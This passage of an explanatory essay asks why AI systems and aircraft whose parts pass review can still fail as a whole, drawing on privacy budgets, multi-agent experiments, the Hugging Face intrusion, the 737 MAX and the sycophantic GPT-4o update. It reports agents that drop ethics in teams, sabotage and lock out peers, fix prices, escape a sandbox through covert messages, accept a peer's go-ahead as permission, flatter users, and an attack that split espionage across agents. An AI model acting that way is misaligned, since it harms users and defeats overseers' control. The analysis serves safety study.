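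*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each published result. A procedure has a privacy loss of at most *ε* if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. A loss of 0.1 allows a change of about 10.5%. NIST reports that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used the method successfully.

If the noise in each release is independent, the probability of a series of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. The factors by which one person's data can change those probabilities therefore multiply, and the losses, which are the exponents of those factors, add. Ten releases with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1.0, so one person's data can change the probability of the whole series by a factor of at most *e*, or about 2.7.

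An organisation can use this result to set a *privacy budget*, the largest total loss it will accept, and divide it among its planned releases. Dividing a budget of 1.0 among ten counts gives the noise in each count a standard deviation of about 14. Dividing it among 100 counts raises that to about 141, which would make the figures useless for a small company. Steinke shows that no better total is possible in general under this strict definition. But the worst case is rare. With ten counts of the usual kind, it requires all ten random errors to be positive, which happens about once in 1,000 times. Organisations that accept a tiny probability of exceeding the limit can therefore publish more accurate figures.

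A guarantee about each part means little if nobody limits the total. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) examined how Apple collected data such as new words and emojis. The privacy loss for each item was only 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total of up to 16 a day, so the permitted loss could reach 480 after 30 days. Even a loss of 16 allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of nearly nine million depending on the user's data. These figures are upper limits and do not show that Apple learned anybody's secrets, but they show that a strict rule for each item can coexist with almost no guarantee about the total. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the exact size of a privacy budget matters less than what it covers and how long the guarantee lasts.

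### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers use another method, *assume-guarantee reasoning*, when a property of the whole is not simply the sum of the parts' contributions. They verify each part under stated assumptions about the others, then check that the others satisfy those assumptions.

The two tools from the leak example could work together safely if the reading tool is guaranteed to mark every private record it hands over, and the posting tool is guaranteed to publish nothing private as long as all private data arrive marked. An engineer can verify each tool separately and then check that the reading tool's guarantee satisfies the posting tool's assumption. If someone later inserts a tool that summarises records and drops the marks, that assumption fails, even though neither original tool has changed.

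This also explains the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software treated a signal from the legs as touchdown, but the signal did not guarantee touchdown because the legs also produced it while unfolding. Checking the software's assumption against the legs' behaviour could have exposed the mismatch before launch.

If two parts are each guaranteed to stay within a limit only as long as the other does, both can exceed it without violating either guarantee. Engineers often solve this by proving that both parts start within the limit, and that each will stay within it at the next step if the other has done so up to that point.

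Spera points out that assume-guarantee reasoning checks a fixed arrangement of parts for a property specified in advance. This is a limitation for AI agents, which may acquire new tools while in use. A developer could require a new check whenever an agent gains a tool, but would still have to know which outcomes to rule out.

### Specifying the interface and the total

The successes and failures differ mainly in how much someone has specified about the connections between the parts.

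| Guarantee about each part | Does it carry over to the whole? | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach a forbidden outcome | Not in general | Every rule has only one precondition |
| The advertiser treats similar people similarly | Not in general | The website picks an advertiser by lottery before anyone bids |
| The agent accepts correction | Not in general | The values of the agents' actions add up |
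| The release has a limited privacy loss | Yes, but the losses add up | Someone limits the total |
| The part works correctly under stated assumptions | Yes, for the specified property | The other parts satisfy the assumptions |

An *interface* is the set of ways one part can affect another. In the advertising example, each advertiser's fairness test left out the competition for space, which is part of the interface. The single-agent test of corrigibility likewise left out the other agent's influence, because it assumed the other agent was off.

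Differential privacy needs only a short description of the interface because, as *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) explains, a recipient cannot weaken a private procedure's guarantee by transforming its output. Without added noise, the relationships between results matter much more. *3.2.4 Composition*, a text on publishing exact counts, describes a case in which knowing one answer leaves only two possible values for the next. The guarantee composes in that setting if what one answer reveals about another is limited.

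A total budget also needs someone to track how much of it has been used. Steinke notes that organisations holding data on the same people can each use differential privacy without coordinating, and their combined releases will still be private to some degree. But if two companies each use a budget of 1.0 on data about the same person, the combined loss can reach 2.0, and neither company can calculate this without knowing the other's budget. AI regulators face the same difficulty, and they also have no agreed unit for harms such as manipulation or loss of control. They would need at least a rough unit before they could set a total and divide it among developers.

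### How far do the counterexamples reach?

The theorems show that safe parts do not always make a safe whole, but they do not show how often real systems fail. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues at Google, 2019) reports both a counterexample and a more encouraging result in practice.

One example is a system that recommends books by multiplying two scores, one for how likely a reader is to click on a book and one for how highly the reader would rate it.

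| Score | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Under either score alone, one non-white author ranks first and the other last, with the two white authors in between, so both groups are equally visible. When the system multiplies the scores, the white authors rank first and second, because their two middling scores have a higher product than each non-white author's one high score and one low score.

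Wang and colleagues then ran tests on real data, including data from a large commercial recommendation system. Improving any single component was not enough to make the whole system fair, but improving all of them separately was highly effective. Their results cover only certain measures of fairness in recommendation systems, so they provide little evidence about groups of agents. But they show that a property can mostly carry over from the components to the whole in practice, even without a general guarantee, and that a developer has to measure the whole system to find out whether it does.

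Testing the parts is worthwhile even when it cannot prove that the whole is safe. In Spera's model, adding capabilities never removes an outcome that was already within reach, so any group that contains an unsafe agent is itself unsafe. One failed component test therefore shows that the group is unsafe, although the group may still be unsafe if every component passes. The same inference does not hold for fairness. Dwork and Ilvento showed that a careful designer can build a fair system from parts that seem unfair on their own, so rejecting those parts could mean rejecting a fair system.

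## What happens when agents that behave well alone work together?

Researchers have proved theorems about groups of AI agents and have also begun experimenting on *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents act in a shared setting and affect one another. Some groups behaved much worse than a single agent on the same task, while others behaved about as well. The result depended heavily on the model.

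### The same model, alone and in a team

The most direct comparison is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mainly by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to an "AI organization", a team of agents with different roles that exchange messages and share a goal. They used the same model in both cases, so that any difference would come from how the work was organised.

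In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a business consultancy. The researchers based each client's request on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, so the client could gain by harming people. In the team, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal.

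The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more readers. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers could score these programs directly by counting the false articles they recommended and the sepsis cases they missed.

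For the consultancy tasks, seven language models from different companies scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics score measured how well the proposal followed principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, so it tested compliance with a developer's own specification.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, the teams did better than the single agent on business value but worse on ethics. The single agent's average ethics score was 2.92 points higher. Some of this lead came from refusals, which score highly on ethics and were more common when the agent worked alone. With all refusals removed, the lead was still 2.27 points.

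In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. It mentioned that its most profitable customers included lower-income households and minority communities, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. The single agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 7 on ethics and 2 on business value. A team of agents proposed looking for customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and selling them loans designed to be refinanced after 18 months. It scored 2.5 on ethics and 5.5 on business value.

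Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. They had to consider what each proposal would do if a company carried it out, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and teams' proposals 0.38. The language models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was somewhat smaller with human raters but still large.

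### How a team loses sight of a shared rule

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found that one cause of the failure was the division of labour. An agent assigned to project revenue or search the web usually did so without asking how the proposal would affect customers. An agent working alone had to consider the whole request, and it almost always addressed the ethical problem in its written reasoning.

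Some team members refused, but the agents willing to continue stopped emailing them, so the agent writing the proposal received contributions mostly from the willing ones. A team can therefore continue after one member refuses, whereas a refusal by an agent working alone stops the work.

The agents were also too accommodating towards one another. When one suggested something harmful, others often added a warning instead of rejecting the idea. In the bank task, the team responded to agents' ethical concerns by adding a plan to document the business reasons for its proposal. This would help the bank defend itself against regulators, but it didn't make the proposal less harmful.

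The software teams had similar problems. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation saying that the program should limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the most misleading articles first. False stories made up 88% of the program's recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The client had asked for less than 5%. The ranking would have made sense for human moderators, who need to see the worst articles first. The failure may therefore have been a mismatch between two reasonable parts, as in the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, rather than a decision to spread falsehoods.

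Shen and colleagues report that simple review steps failed to close the gap, although they give no figures for how much these steps helped. Each programming agent had to get another agent's approval before its work was accepted, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed. In one run, an agent that had received no instructions about misinformation chose a method that maximised it. The reviewer had written a more balanced ranking method, but it approved the work without mentioning the conflict.

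Reorganising the team made little difference either. The researchers tried 90 versions of the consultancy, with three to 16 agents in hierarchies, flat teams and random networks. The number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered most. Adding even a few such agents to a well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain in business value.

### Does every model show the gap?

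Shen and colleagues tested five models, and not all of them behaved worse in teams.

| Model | Teams compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Much lower ethics scores, higher business scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A similarly large gap |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost no gap on average in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but a gap in the news task |
| GPT-4.1 | No clear gap, because the single agent also scored low on ethics |
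| GPT-5-mini | No clear gap in ethics, and teams often did worse on business because agents failed to send emails correctly |

Working in a team lowered the average ethics score in the consultancy tasks by 0.48 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for Opus 4.1, but by only 0.05 for Opus 4.5, which came out three months later. Shen and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had added safety training for agents, but they did not test this. The teams' lead over single agents in business value also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06. This suggests that much of the older teams' success came from doing things a single agent would have declined to do.

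These figures also show that testing one agent can reveal little about a team. Opus 4.5 scored only 0.07 higher on ethics than Opus 4.1 when working alone, but about 0.50 higher in teams. A policy reviewer who tested only single agents would have rated the two models almost equally, although Opus 4.5 was far safer to use in a team.

The researchers claim only that in some realistic situations, a model follows its developer's specification when it works alone but not when it works in a team. They chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, so the results do not show how often teams misbehave in ordinary work. Only one person rated each of the 74 proposals, and the raters were not experts in ethics or law. The newest model in the study dates from November 2025, and later ones may behave differently. In their blog summary of the work, Shen and colleagues conclude that good results for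 single agents do not show that a system of many agents will behave well.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Shen and colleagues studied teams with a common goal, but agents can also have competing goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. It also lists seven risk factors, any of which may contribute to more than one kind of failure.

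| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, which can lead to deception, conflict or poor coordination |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections greatly changes how the group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choices about which agents to use, rewards undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops |
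| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, so they miss agreements that would benefit them all |
| Emergent agency | A group develops goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new weaknesses and new kinds of attack |

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on all three failures. To study coordination, the researchers gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, mainly because they kept to separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents completed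 a high proportion of their changes while also doing a substantial amount of shared work.

Groups also failed to use what their members knew. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts favouring the right one were held by individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so testing agents one at a time would have missed the problem.

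In the experiment on conflict, three copies of the same model each received a harmless instruction to translate the same program into a different programming language. None knew about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised what they were doing. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had locked the others out first. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions, as the agents had agreed among themselves.

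To test for collusion, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same cost. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of such a market, sellers undercut one another until the price falls close to cost. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but identical prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because competition can also bring every seller to the same price. Matching prices would be stronger evidence if they stayed well above cost.

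Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so a small bad habit that might cause no trouble in one agent can make a whole system fail. In one experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. When they had no other way to coordinate, they checked for openings up to 30 times a second and overwhelmed it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different models, but still to behave more alike than people would.

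### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-known real case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. But some of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, then broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test.

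According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nobody had told the agents to cooperate, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some began calling themselves a "swarm". Many had been stuck on their tasks. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents continued after they had found the right answer because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The intrusion did not improve their scores.

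The messages changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to interfere with another company's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Other agents read the messages and declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI's staff had trouble sharing information too. One internal team noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the staff who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Their rebuild of the affected service happened to erase the messages, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

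The incident is weak evidence about products that have passed a safety review. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it had made the models less likely to refuse requests involving cyberattacks, and had turned off the filters that block such activity in its products. It was also not running its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning during these tests. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

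It is also unclear how much of the misbehaviour came from the group. Anderson points out that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour that had already begun. But the group clearly made the agents more capable, because they could use methods that others had discovered. Anderson also describes a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which copies of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs of a cybersecurity test. Agents from two developers have now cooperated without permission, though in both cases they were being tested on hacking.

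People can also exploit the division of labour deliberately. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and giving them to separate agents, so each agent saw too little to recognise the attack. Ethical concerns were lost in much the same way in the teams Shen and colleagues studied, though nobody intended it.

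### Evidence that groups add less than feared

Groups of agents are not always more capable than the same number of agents working separately. In one test with Mythos Preview, however, the group found many more flaws. Anthropic asked 45 cooperating agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, and compared them with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. The group found 266 flaws, and the independent agents found 21. The group also used more computation, at 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) compared with 6.5 million.

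The group's apparent threefold advantage per token is misleading, because about half of the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable on the core code alone. A rough calculation gives about five flaws per million tokens for the group and three for the independent agents, so the group may have had a modest advantage. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, which suggests that a developer would gain by using both.

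Anderson doubts that this result carries over to real attacks. An independent agent can find a flaw entirely within its own part of the code, but an attacker may need to connect flaws in several places. Many agents acting at once can also do more before defenders respond. The Hugging Face case supports this argument, since the agents combined discoveries from separate test runs.

Some evidence also suggests that bad behaviour need not spread easily. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risk of misaligned ideas passing from one agent to another is currently easy to mitigate. This may be partly because it is hard to invent messages as persuasive as those that would emerge in a real group. Anderson also mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues on influence through hidden associations in text, which would be much harder to filter out.

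This, together with the results for Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5, is a good reason to doubt that groups of agents inevitably behave worse than their members. But the improvement may not continue by itself. Anthropic found that more capable models were not always better at cooperating and could use force against other agents more quickly.

OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised cooperation came from training in which agents worked together with permission. It is now teaching its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which might have stopped the agent that accepted the go-ahead. But an agent that distrusts other agents too much will also ignore a peer that has the one fact the group needs. Anthropic argues that simply making agents more or less trusting will therefore solve one of these problems but worsen the other.

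Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business. In a simulated market, Claude then lied, threatened its rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. According to Anderson, this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

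## Why can a product pass review and still cause widespread harm?

In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first approved in 1967. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Several official inquiries examined the certification, so the public knows far more about how the plane passed review than about how any AI release did.

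### How Boeing and the FAA assessed MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing compensated partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

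A false reading from one sensor could activate MCAS. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how this happened on both flights. On the Indonesian plane, operated by Lion Air, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but it activated again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. The flight recorder logged more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in about six minutes.

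The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review the certification. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Boeing described the purpose, inputs and limits of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the 737 NG, and the information reached separate groups of FAA staff. JATR believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have asked for further analysis, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface with which pilots raise the nose.

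The rules encouraged piecemeal assessment. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, it has to assess the changes and the areas they affect. MCAS was a change, but the sensor it relied on was the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not affect it, so the sensor fell outside the review. Because the sensor affected MCAS, JATR recommended that reviewers also examine "areas affecting a change". JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

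Boeing also overlooked that MCAS made a single faulty sensor more dangerous, because its engineers concentrated on the worst case. They had analysed what would happen if one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings, and had classed that double failure as catastrophic. They therefore did not revise the analysis when they added MCAS.

Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and extended it to low speeds during flight testing. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the software after this change. However, the NTSB reports that Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and kept the same hazard rating.

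### The assumptions about pilots

That rating was "major", the second-lowest of four levels. It determined how strict the safety requirements would be, and it depended on pilots responding quickly. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and follow memorised emergency procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

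Boeing tested the hazard by making the stabiliser move in a simulator, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. The simulator pilots therefore did not face its other effects. On the accident flights, false readings from the sensor also made the captain's control column shake, a stall warning, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

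The assumed response time was four seconds: one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS could move the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move just over one degree before the pilot intervened. The first movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, enough to move the stabiliser more than twice as far. JATR found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on response times. The guidance was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

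Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond had some basis. On the Lion Air plane's previous flight, another crew faced the same fault, switched off the automatic movement after several activations, and landed safely. But the three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

JATR concluded that, in general, where the rules do not cover every scenario, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, said the problem with the MAX was that "it was compliant and not safe", as quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

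This was somewhat too simple. JATR asked the FAA to re-examine whether the plane complied with several rules, including one on stalls, and said the scattered documents made compliance hard to judge. Its chair also credited the certification system with helping to keep fatal crashes to about one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. A process that works well for most parts of most aircraft can still miss a dangerous connection between two parts.

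### The steps of a policy review

An AI developer's policy review has no equivalent of the FAA's thousands of pages of rules, but it involves similar decisions. The MAX shows how each can go wrong:

- **Scope:** what the reviewers examine. For the MAX, this was the changes and the areas they affected, which left out the sensor.
- **Baseline:** what they compare the product with. Boeing relied heavily on comparison with the 737 NG.
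- **Tests:** which conditions they try. Boeing tested the stabiliser's movement without the alerts that would accompany it.
- **Sign-off:** who can approve or stop the release. The FAA first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Boeing's unit for such work had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45.
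- **Conditions for withdrawal:** what would make them take the product back. After the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the plane in the United States three days after the second crash.

Each decision in a review can limit later ones. If a risk is outside the review's scope, reviewers are unlikely to have a test for it, and whoever signs off will see only good results.

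### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own account of how the update passed its review. No outside inquiry has examined the documents as JATR did for Boeing.

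OpenAI trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers sample requests, OpenAI scores the answers using several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

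Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while users score them 0.5 and 1.0. If one change gives users' ratings a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.73. If a second change adds another tenth, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.74. Someone who tested either change alone would find the honest answer still ahead.

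OpenAI tested the combined model before release, rather than only its parts. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly covered misuse by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

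The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results.

The company completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the product was software, the withdrawal was much faster than the grounding of the MAX, but restoring the old model did not undo any decisions people made on the new one's advice.

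Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the update harmed. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a slight effect could have reached many of them. The case is good evidence that an unwanted behaviour can pass review and spread widely within days, but it provides little evidence of how much damage followed.

### A bad rule and a question that was too narrow

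Meta's reviewers made a different kind of mistake by approving rules that let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The reviewers included legal, public policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist. In August 2025, Reuters reported on the rules, which were part of an internal document of more than 200 pages on what the chatbots could say. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, calling them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

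Even one such conversation with a child is unacceptable, and anyone who read the rule carefully could have seen that without forecasting total use or studying how the chatbot would interact with other systems. The review failed at its own task, and a chatbot that followed the approved rule would have done harm while complying with company policy.

One can distinguish such a failure from a review that was too narrow by asking whether careful people following the same procedure would have stopped the product. Careful reviewers at Meta should have done so. At OpenAI, they might well have approved the product anyway, because the procedure included no test of sycophancy and the available figures were good. The testers' doubts make the answer less clear, since OpenAI could have delayed the release to investigate them. The company now says that launching was the wrong decision.

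The MAX combined both kinds of failure. The rule on changed products kept the review narrow even when people followed it, and Boeing also withheld evidence that belonged in the review. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a simulator test that Boeing did not tell the FAA about, in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic".

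The report also quotes minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing did provide some documents that called MCAS new, but the plan shows that a company can influence a review's scope by choosing what to call a change.

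Investigators disagree about how much the narrow scope mattered. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported that all the experts it asked said certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the plane called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have had to meet many safety rules adopted since 1967. Even the committee recommended that reviewers consider the combined effect of several changes over time, which suggests that it also saw a weakness in the procedure.

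The remedy depends on why the review failed. A company that approves a bad rule needs better reviewers, or outsiders who can overrule them. If the review covers too little, more diligent reviewers will mostly reach the same result, so the company needs to add a question to the review.

### Small steps from one release to the next

Reviewers often compare a product with the version it replaces, which they already know, so they can concentrate on what has changed. A/B tests also compare a new version with the current one. But small changes for the worse can add up to a large one over a series of releases without any of them failing.

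Suppose a developer measures how often its model flatters people who need honest advice. The developer allows each release to be up to two percentage points worse than the baseline, and each release is one point worse than the last.

| Release | Flattering answers | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No comparison | No comparison |
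| 2 | 11% | 1 point worse, passes | 1 point worse, passes |
| 3 | 12% | 1 point worse, passes | 2 points worse, passes |
| 4 | 13% | 1 point worse, passes | 3 points worse, fails |
| 11 | 20% | 1 point worse, passes | 10 points worse, fails |

A developer that compares each release only with the one before it can double the rate of flattery in ten steps. Comparing each release with the first would stop the increase at the fourth step.

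Setting the tolerance to zero would not fully solve the problem, because small differences are hard to measure. If the developer tests each version on 1,000 conversations and the true rate is 10% for both, chance alone will produce a gap of at least one percentage point almost half the time. Reviewers would therefore have good reason to dismiss a one-point increase as noise. A ten-point increase since the first release would be clear, but only if someone compared the latest version with the first.

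The 737 shows the same pattern over half a century. The MAX was the twelfth version derived from the 1967 original. Boeing's list of differences from the 737 NG contained 201 significant changes and mentioned MCAS only briefly. JATR found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety improvements.

Newly certified airliners have commonly had a safety system that helps pilots decide which of several alerts to deal with first. Boeing asked the FAA for an exception for the MAX, arguing that the system would cost too much and that pilots would benefit from a familiar cockpit. The FAA agreed. According to the House Transportation Committee, some experts told reporters that the system might have reduced the confusion on the two accident flights.

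A fixed baseline has drawbacks of its own. If the first release was poor, matching it proves little. A newer model that flatters slightly more may also be worth having if it makes far fewer factual errors. A developer can address both problems by setting an absolute limit for each serious harm and recording how far every release moves towards it. Such a record would make the EU's Code of Practice safer, because the Code lets developers do less assessment of a model that resembles one they have already accepted.

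### Slow effects and total use

People rate an answer within seconds, but they may discover months later that it was bad advice. If a chatbot praises someone's plan to quit a job without savings, that person may well give it a thumbs-up. A short A/B test would count that rating as a success and end before the person ran out of money. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

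Boeing also wrongly concluded that several unwanted activations of MCAS were no worse than one, because pilots would restore the plane's balance after each. The Lion Air crew countered the movements for several minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. Testing one activation could not show how a crew would cope with more than 20.

Reviewers also need to know how many people will use a product, and for what. None of the review steps OpenAI describes included such a forecast. The company says it had not fully recognised that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier. Flattery that is merely irritating in a writing tool can be dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking medication.

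Rare failures and slight effects on common decisions are hard to detect in small tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users ask about a serious personal decision, and that a flattering model raises the share who then act rashly from 1% to 1.1%. That would be 5,000 additional rash decisions a week. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, 100 people would ask such a question, and the expected number of additional rash decisions would be 0.1, so the developer would not detect the effect.

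Long trials could detect more of these effects, but waiting a year before every update would also delay repairs, including those that make a model safer. A company could instead release an update to a growing share of users and keep a comparison group on the old version for longer. This would work best for effects on individual users. It would miss harms that also reach people in the comparison group, such as false stories that users of the new version pass on to them.

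### Who is responsible for the total?

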